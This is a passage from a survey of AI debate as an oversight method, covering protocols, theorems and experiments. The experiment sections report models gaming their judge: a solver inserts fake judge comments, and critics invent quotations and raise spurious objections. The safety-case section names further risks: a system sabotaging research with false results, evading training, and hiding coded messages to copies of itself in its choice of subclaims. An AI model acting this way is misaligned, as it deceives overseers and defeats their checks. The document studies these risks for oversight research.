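Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted to keep recursion so that nobody has to write out the whole tree. Their protocol, prover-estimator debate, gives Bob an easier job than finding the flaw, just as it is much easier for a code reviewer to say which parts look risky and ask for tests than to spot a bug by reading. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If neither of them can locate a flaw, she can't do this, and Bob wins.

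A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or no with that probability. Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice lists *q* subclaims whose answers together settle the current claim.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
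5. The protocol draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the current claim. On average, Alice gains if his new probabilities differ from his old one in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
7. In the last round the judge checks the remaining claim. Alice again says which way Bob's probability is wrong, and she gains or loses according to how far it is from the judge's answer.

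Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The rewards grow by a fixed factor from one round to the next, so the judge's round counts most. A fresh copy of Alice provides the evidence in that round. This copy hasn't seen the debate, so it can't tailor the evidence to it.

### A debate about twelve trials

A small example shows why the rewards have to grow. The question is whether more than half of twelve trials found that a drug works. Eight did, and Alice truthfully answers yes. The debate splits once, into one subclaim per trial. The opening reward has weight 1/16, the consistency check in step 5 has weight 1/4, and the judge's round has weight 1.

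If Bob honestly says 100%, Alice earns only 1/16. If he says 20%, Alice replies that this is too low and lists the trials, which leaves him two main options.

He can switch to giving the correct probabilities for all twelve trials. These imply that the main claim is certain, so his estimate has risen by 80 percentage points. His penalty from the consistency check is 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2.

Bob can instead stay consistent with his 20%. He must then give an 80% probability that the majority is wrong, which requires at least two of the eight positive trials to be mistaken. To make his error as hard to catch as possible, he says that the mistaken pair is equally likely to be any two of the eight, which gives each trial a 20% chance of being mistaken. Alice picks one trial and says that his 80% probability that it is correct is too low. The judge confirms the trial, and Bob loses 0.2.

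| Alice's average gain | Opening | Consistency check | Judge's round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is honest throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Bob lies, then switches to the truth | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Bob lies and stays consistent | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

Bob does best by being honest. Spreading his lie over eight trials reduces an 80-point error to 20 points, but each point counts four times as much in the judge's round. If every round had the same weight, an honest Bob would lose 1 and a consistent liar would lose only 0.4.

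### One hidden flaw among *q* subclaims

This time Alice is the dishonest debater. Her argument needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, but exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which, as with the ten intervals in the argument about primes.

Bob no longer has to guess which subclaim is false. He says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 1/*q* chance of being the false one, which is 10% here. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the check. She can still pick a subclaim and say that Bob's 90% probability of it being true is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise it is false and she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero.

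Hiding the flaw deeper doesn't help her. After three such splits, Bob's probability for the remaining claim is 99.9%, so she can gain at most 0.001 in the judge's round, and on average she still gains nothing. She can gain on average only if she knows something about where the flaw is, because she could then steer away from it. But an estimator of similar ability could learn the same thing and adjust his probabilities.

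### What the theorems guarantee

The July 2026 version of the paper proves two main results about this game. Let *d* be the number of splits from the top claim to a leaf, and let *ρ* be the factor by which rewards grow each round. This factor comes from the argument's stability.

The first result, called completeness, concerns an honest Alice. If she can answer every subclaim that might come up, and her argument is stable enough for the chosen *ρ*, she has a strategy that earns her on average at least

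1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>,

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

The second result, soundness, concerns any Alice at all. There is always an estimator who holds her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / *ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*,

where *η* is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. This holds even if her arguments are unstable and nobody can answer the subclaims. With *ρ* = 2 and *d* = 3, an Alice who is always right can earn at least 1/16, while one who is right 60% of the time earns at most 0.6/16 plus the margin.

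The proof of soundness constructs Bob's strategy from Alice's. At first, Bob considers every combination of answers equally likely. If Alice has any test that can tell his probabilities from the truth on average, the construction shifts his probabilities to defeat that test, then repeats the process. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that she runs out of useful tests after a limited number of shifts. From then on, she can't profit from betting against Bob, even though he may not know the answers.

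Nobody could carry out this construction, because each shift depends on the true answers. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists and isn't too large, but training would have to find it another way.

A third theorem links the two results to an equilibrium. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best reply. Here Alice commits first. Write *S* for 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, and pick a small number *ε*. Suppose that Alice's ability to answer the subclaims and the stability of her arguments each fail on at most a fraction *εS* of questions, and that the debaters play to within *εS* of their best. Then she answers more than 1 − 5*ε* of the questions correctly. The reasoning compares her payoffs:

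- By being honest, she could earn at least (1 − 2*ε*)*S*.
- If she is wrong on a fraction *γ* of questions, a good estimator holds her to (1 − *γ*)*S* + *εS*.
- Imperfect play by the two debaters can hide a difference of less than 2*εS*.

So *γ* must be below 2*ε* + *ε* + 2*ε* = 5*ε*. With *ε* at 1%, *ρ* = 2 and *d* = 3, Alice is right more than 95% of the time, but this requires each condition to fail on no more than about 0.06% of questions.

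The order of play matters for training, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, to keep Bob close to his best reply. They add that a developer can use Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked, since a payoff below a known threshold means it has failed. A high payoff is reassuring only if Bob has stayed close to his best reply, because a dishonest Alice could also get one against a poor estimator.

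### Stability

An argument has stability *ρ* (lower is more robust) if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε* of being wrong, no matter how the errors are correlated.

When the subclaims are interchangeable, stability is the number of true subclaims that support the conclusion divided by the smallest number of them that would have to be false to overturn it.

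| Argument | Supporting subclaims | Errors needed to overturn it | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 of 10 trials support a drug, and more than half is enough | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 400 of 600 trials support it, and more than half is enough | 400 | 100 | 4 |
| 50 of 99 trials support it, and more than half is enough | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| The conclusion needs all *q* subclaims | *q* | 1 | *q* |

A two-thirds majority has a stability of about 4 for any large number of trials, because a sixth of all the trials, or a quarter of the majority, would have to change sides. The twelve trials in the earlier example also have a stability of 4, because two of the eight in the majority would have to be mistaken. The rewards in that debate therefore grew by a factor of 4.

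The phrase "taken alone" corrects an earlier definition of stability. A preprint had defined it using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others), which caused an error in its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected definition uses marginal probabilities (the probability of each subclaim by itself).

In the example of the 600 trials, suppose each of the 400 positive trials has a 10% chance of being mistaken, independently of the others. About 40 will be mistaken, and the chance that 100 are is negligible. But Bob could claim a 40% chance that a random quarter of the 400 are all mistaken together. Each trial would still have a 10% chance of being mistaken, but the positive trials would have a 40% chance of losing their majority. Alice can challenge only one trial at a time, so she can exploit only an error of 10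 percentage points. The rewards have to be large enough to make up for this, and the corrected definition sets the factor at 4.

### Why long proofs gain little

Every step in a mathematical proof or a long calculation has to be right, so splitting one into *q* steps gives a stability of *q*. Alice can divide a calculation into two halves that both have to be correct, which gives a stability of only 2, but a calculation of a million steps needs about 20 successive splits. Errors can then grow by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

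To see the effect on training, take a tree with ten subclaims under each claim and three levels of splits. In an ordinary recursive debate, a Bob who guesses finds a single hidden flaw once in 1,000 debates, so the reward gap between an honest and a dishonest Alice is about 1/1,000. Leaving constants aside, prover-estimator debate has a gap of 1/*ρ*⁴:

| Stability of each split | Reward gap |
|---|---|
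| 2 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 1/256 |
| 10 | 1/10,000 |

A gap of 1/16 is more than 60 times the ordinary one, so far fewer debates are enough to detect the difference during training. When stability is above about 5.6, the new protocol has the smaller gap, partly because the formula includes an extra factor of *ρ* for the opening reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove purely mathematical claims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

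### What the protocol gives up

Alice can lose with a correct argument if every argument she can find for her true answer is fragile. Bob can then defeat her by doubting each subclaim a little, just as he would if she were lying. The protocol can't distinguish these cases, so it rejects both. In the code example, Alice needs enough tests that the case for the pull request survives doubts about any few of them. She needs only one stable argument, and training should teach her to look for it. But a pull request may depend on a single function, and no collection of other tests can make up for uncertainty about that function.

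The guarantee also holds only on average over the questions used in training. An Alice who is right 95% of the time is wrong about 500 questions in 10,000, and the theorem doesn't rule out that those are the questions that matter most.

Bob's side is expensive as well. The proof gives him a circuit whose size is proportional to

*q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup> · *n* · *d*² / *η*²,

where *n* is the length of the question. For ten subclaims, the exponential term alone is about a billion. With *d* = 3, *ρ* = 2 and *ε* = 1%, the whole expression comes to about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per bit of the question, and each operation may consult Alice's model. This is an upper bound, and a trained estimator might do far better. But the exponential term has a simple cause, which is that Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and 600 trials have more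 than 10¹⁸⁰. The theorem treats *q* as a small constant, so in practice it doesn't cover a single split into 600 trials, even though the stability of that split is only 4.

### Choosing the subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published in October 2026 by some of the same authors, has a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round. The judge checks whatever is left after the last round.

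Alice says that eight of the twelve trials are positive. If her conclusion is false, at least two of those eight claims must be false. Bob picks one of the eight at random, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one, even if he has no idea which trials are suspect. If she had claimed 50 positive trials out of 99, he would have rejected the split as too sensitive.

When the subclaims aren't interchangeable, Bob gives each a weight so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible and picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. That smallest sum equals the stability of the split. With eight positive trials, each trial gets a weight of 1/2, since errors in any two could overturn the majority, and the weights sum to 4.

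If every split has a stability of at most *ρ*, Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. With *ρ* = 2 and *d* = 3, that probability is at least 1/8, so 23 debates give him at least a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If his chance were one in 1,000 per debate, he would need about 3,000 debates. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so a single loss shows that her answer or her argument was bad.

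This protocol removes two weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. It works for each question separately, and each debater can follow the prescribed honest strategy whatever strategy the other uses. Bob also doesn't need a table of every combination of answers to the 600 trials, because he can get the weights from symmetry. But Alice still loses when her only arguments are fragile.

### How few judgements are enough

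A cleverer choice of subclaim can't remove that last limitation. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that if every split has a stability of at least *ρ*, checking the answer with 95% reliability takes at least 0.9 × *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup> human judgements. This holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and question Alice freely. For a tree with six levels in which every claim needs all ten of its subclaims, that means judging at least 900,000 of the million leaves.

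This seems to contradict *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026), which showed that a judge needs to read very few bits of a debate and proved that this number can't be much lower. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read about 20 bits, and reading at random reduces that by only about three.

The two results differ in what they assume about Bob. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, he has unlimited computing power, so he can find the flaw and the judge only has to check where he points. The 900,000 judgements are needed when Bob can't find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of limited computing power on their result as an open question. For obfuscated arguments, Bob's computing power matters far more than how quickly the judge can read.

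The lower bound also assumes that human judgement is a black box, meaning that the debaters can ask what a person would say but can't use any regular pattern in the answers. Chen and colleagues show that if the black box is instead a database that follows a simple algebraic formula, a single AI system can prove its result to a judge who looks up just one entry, even when the result depends on every entry being right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls it implausible that such methods would carry over to people, since they would require something like reading the code behind human judgement. A protocol might still work by using some weaker kind of regularity, or by letting Bob exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, but nobody has yet found one of either kind.

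### What a safety case would still need

Even a perfect theorem about debate would not show that an AI system is safe to use. The 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets out what else a developer would have to establish. It considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The argument for trusting this system rests on four claims:

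1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The system stays honest after the developer puts it to use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Prover-estimator debate mainly supports the second claim. Its theorems describe behavior at or near an equilibrium, and the first claim is that training reaches one. A system could prevent this by deliberately avoiding certain strategies during training, so the sketch also calls for guarantees about exploration. For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training during use, because the questions may change. The fourth is needed because the theorem allows a fraction of wrong answers. Scattered mistakes may be tolerable in a research assistant, but being right 95% of the time isn't enough if one wrong answer could cause a disaster.

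Brown-Cohen and colleagues name two further problems that their protocol does not solve. One is systematic error in the human judgements, since the proofs assume that the judge's final answer is correct. The other is that Alice could hide information in her choice of subclaims. If she has 1,024 equally good ways to split a claim, her choice can encode ten bits, and a hundred such choices can encode a thousand. She could use them to pass a message to another copy of herself without making a false claim, and the rewards would not discourage it. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) looks for ways to stop a system from exploiting choices like these, which its reward does not determine.

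## What experiments with people and language models show

Most experiments on debate ask whether hearing two sides helps a less knowledgeable judge pick the true answer. A few recent ones also train the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Far fewer experiments test the recursive structures that the theorems describe. The one small trial of prover-estimator debate failed, and nobody appears to have published a test of recursive debate with the leading models of 2026.

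### Training models on debates

The best evidence that debate works as a training method comes from the Google experiment in which one model both solved mathematics problems and criticised the solutions. Kenton and colleagues compared this with training in which a weaker model judged each solution without a critic. The judge never changed. Every problem had a known answer, which the researchers used only to measure progress.

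Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. It used authoritative language, declared some problems flawed and inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and the judge's written assessments had shrunk from 3,000 words to 500. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking.

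With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on problems held back from training peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy then stayed near its peak. On questions without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

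Training did not make the critic honest. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely conceded. Some of its objections pointed to real gaps, but others were quibbles, such as whether the numbers in a problem should be real or complex. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

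This fits Shah's proof, in which only the first speaker has a reason to be honest. The solver became accurate even when it was instructed to give wrong answers, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. That is a mild test, though, since a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic separately, with rewards based on the known answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but learning to convince the weak judge of the right verdict was harder and slower.

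The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and it often swayed the judge. When the solver could give a rebuttal, the judge stayed more reliable, and accuracy nearly matched that of the stronger judge without a rebuttal, possibly because the critic no longer had the last word.

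Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier problems. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver in that experiment also became more accurate, but that the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. They note that the model could already solve and judge most of the problems before training. Both experiments suggest that debate can improve answers, but their results differ on whether the judge stays reliable.

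### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Debate can help even when the judge sees everything the debaters see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. A stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of that model said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The paper compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and nobody responds.

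They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct answers and identifying wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly even if most answers are correct. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the answer themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
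|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The range in the first row reflects two different instructions to the judge. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

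Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better at spotting wrong answers than a judge who saw only the answer, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairs.

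Gemini 3 Flash was a much better judge when it heard a critic, even though it was far weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Working alone, Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles and Pro solved 62.5%. Larger gaps may be more of a problem. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of Engels and colleagues (2025), debate did best of four oversight games at a given difference in strength, but success in all four fell as the stronger side improved.

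In the first three pairs, judges accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the bet behind debate, this means that *d*, the chance that a faulty answer survives, fell while *h*, the chance that a correct one survives, barely changed, which is what a developer wants. However, the critic was free to agree, and both sides could win. The experiment therefore shows what a useful second opinion can do, but it is weaker evidence about a critic who gains by misleading the judge.

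Rebuttals made no measurable difference here. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with or without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit from a rebuttal with their standard judge. Rebuttals may matter mainly when the judge is easy to mislead and the critic has learned to exploit this.

### People who start with the wrong belief

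*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers ten little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about these technologies in three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Participants chose between the statements before and after reading a debate. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic.

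Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single advocate, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. This shows that an opponent can help people correct a mistaken belief, but 57.6% is still far below the 90% accuracy that Barnes and colleagues wanted from their human debates.

Confident verdicts were more often right. Of the people who reported at least 75% confidence after a debate, 74% were right. This sample included participants who later discussed the question in groups. Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

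Language models gave less consistent results when they judged the same debates:

- GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this could be chance.
- Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The first two had probably learned many of the facts already, which left little room for improvement. Gemma's fall is more worrying because it suggests that a weak judge can do worse after a debate between a strong liar and a strong honest debater than it would alone. A developer who uses models to judge most training debates can't assume that a result from human judges also applies to model judges.

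*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue better for what they already believe. This would favour the truth if a model's beliefs were mostly correct, but the questions were subjective, so the experiment couldn't measure whether the judge got them right. The paper also found that a judge tended to favour the second speaker when the debaters took turns, so in the 2026 experiment both debaters wrote at the same time.

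### The trial of prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, built a version of prover-estimator debate and trained language models to play it. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover opened by claiming that a particular answer was correct. Larger language models judged the leaves by majority vote over several checks.

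Guan and Hou report that the debaters didn't learn to reason truthfully and instead either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into play that revealed nothing useful. They attribute this to training in small steps, which can fail to find a good equilibrium even when the game has one. They also argue that the models' small size doesn't fully account for the failure.

The trial is too limited to show whether the protocol works. Both debaters began as copies of a one-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. Training ran for at most 100 iterations and updated the prover every fifth iteration, so at most 20 times. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability.

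The rewards also differed from those in the zero-sum game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts on subclaims throughout the debate, whereas the judge in the zero-sum game checks only the last claim. A developer could train an estimator this way only if judging those subclaims took little effort, in which case there would be less need for recursion. The warning about training still applies, because the theorems don't show how to reach an equilibrium.

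### Can people check an argument one step at a time?

Weak factored cognition requires people to recognise a sound argument when they see only a small part of it. Ought (2020) tested this with human participants and no machine learning. The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps.

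Participants did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones when they saw no supporting argument, but did better than chance when the claims came with one or two levels of support. Ought concluded that checking arguments in pieces can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, because people notice implausible steps in the case for a false claim. It described the analysis as exploratory and warned of methodological limitations. Participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method fragile even for short arguments.

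Disagreement of this kind adds up over a long argument. The problem remains even though a debate checks only one step, because Bob chooses that step and would pick one that people tend to reject by mistake.

The experiment supports a modest version of the weak form, in which people can check some simple arguments more accurately than by guessing. It doesn't test the strong form or address Wentworth's objection that people are bad at dividing up problems themselves, because the participants received ready-made arguments.

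### The first test of lying against refuting

Irving, Christiano and Amodei ran the first experiment on debate in their 2018 paper. They trained a judge to recognise handwritten digits from only a few pixels. Two programs then defended different digits, one of them correct, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which saw nothing else of the image.

| Pixels the judge saw | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with debate |
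|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

Each program chose pixels that helped its own side, so the liar could mislead the judge by showing only the parts of a 7 that look like a 1. The honest program usually won anyway, because it could reveal a part that didn't fit the liar's answer. This shows that an honest opponent can counter selective evidence. But neither program could change a pixel's value or explain one away, so the experiment doesn't test the persuasive language that makes human debates hard to judge.

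### Stories the judge could not read

Experiments from 2022 to 2024 moved from images to language, mostly using stories and questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The debaters knew the whole story, while the judge had limited access to it or saw only the quotations the debaters chose. This was a convenient way to give debaters more knowledge than the judge when language models were still too weak to outperform people on most questions.

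*Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used people as both debaters and judges, and a sequel let the debaters reply to each other. *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) let people argue and question each other at greater length. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in which the judge sees the same information as the debaters.

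| Experiment | Judge | What the judge lacked | Comparison | Result with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | People | A full reading of the story | The same task without arguments | No improvement |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | The story, except for quotations | Consultancy, 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Weaker models | The story, except for quotations | Judge alone, 48% | 76% |
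| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People | The story, except for quotations | Judge alone, 60% | 88% |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Weaker models | The story in some tasks, nothing in others | Consultancy and judge alone | Better than consultancy; better than the judge alone with a hidden story, mixed without one |

In the 2022 experiments, debate didn't help human judges, but the exchanges were very short and gave debaters little chance to expose each other's errors. In 2023, longer debates helped human judges when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that models that were better at persuading judges also led them to the truth more often, as long as the judges heard both sides.

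Some comparisons with consultancy need care, because consultants often had to defend a wrong answer in half the cases. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that an AI judge in earlier work believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge would be right in about 90% of the cases where the consultant defended the right answer and 10% of those where it defended a wrong one, or 50% overall, which almost any protocol could beat.

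*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a judge trained to give well-calibrated probabilities, and trained the debaters through self-play. The questions came from QuALITY, and the judge could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Judge accuracy rose as the debaters got better at winning. According to Michael, debate was the only protocol tested in which stronger debaters significantly improved accuracy.

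When the story is hidden from the judge, debate helps in a way that may not generalise. If a quotation settles the question, the honest debater only has to find it, and the judge gains information they didn't have. In 2024, one could reasonably suspect that this explained most of the benefit. The 2026 results on code, puzzles and mathematics show that debate can also help when nothing is hidden from the judge, provided the critic has something useful to add and the judge can use it.

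### What short debates leave untested

Nearly all these experiments examine a single exchange instead of following one branch of an argument tree to a leaf. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes this as a deliberate choice. Its design used one continuous transcript with no explicit tree, and the judge considered the whole argument instead of a single disputed point. The designers expected this to be less brittle, but accepted that some questions would take an extreme amount of work to settle and others might be impossible to settle.

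A debate with a fixed number of turns stops whether or not anyone has reached a claim the judge can check. It therefore can't show whether debaters would learn to stall, argue in circles or support one false claim with another indefinitely. Three turns each is hardly enough to distinguish an endless argument from an unfinished one.

The questions also make obfuscation unlikely. In a reading test, the honest debater can look for the passage that contradicts a lie. In a programming problem, one input that produces the wrong output refutes a solution. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that its questions were hard because they needed specialist knowledge, not because they required many steps of reasoning in which a flaw can go unnoticed.

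Work on mathematical proofs comes a little closer. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models using one system that criticises a proof and another that criticises the criticism, a method that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes as similar to debate. The method tests whether a model can catch false objections. But it doesn't split a disputed claim into subclaims and pursue one of them, so it doesn't test what happens when the critic has to choose a subclaim without knowing which one is wrong.

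Short debates still test the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the false side won as often as the true one when the evidence was simple and the flaw was easy to find, longer and more complicated debates probably wouldn't favor the truth either. The honest side mostly won more often, clearly in the digit experiment and the debates about hidden stories, and more narrowly when people judged unfamiliar technologies. Its advantage seems to depend heavily on whether it has decisive evidence to show and whether the judge will check it.

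A direct test of obfuscation would need questions whose answers the researchers know, and arguments for wrong answers whose flaws the debaters can't find. For example, a researcher could multiply two large secret primes, have one model argue that the product is prime, and see whether its opponent can still win without finding a factor. Similar questions would be harder to find outside mathematics. People wrote the obfuscated arguments in the 2020 human debates, and nobody appears to have measured how often models learn to produce such arguments when they are trained on debates.
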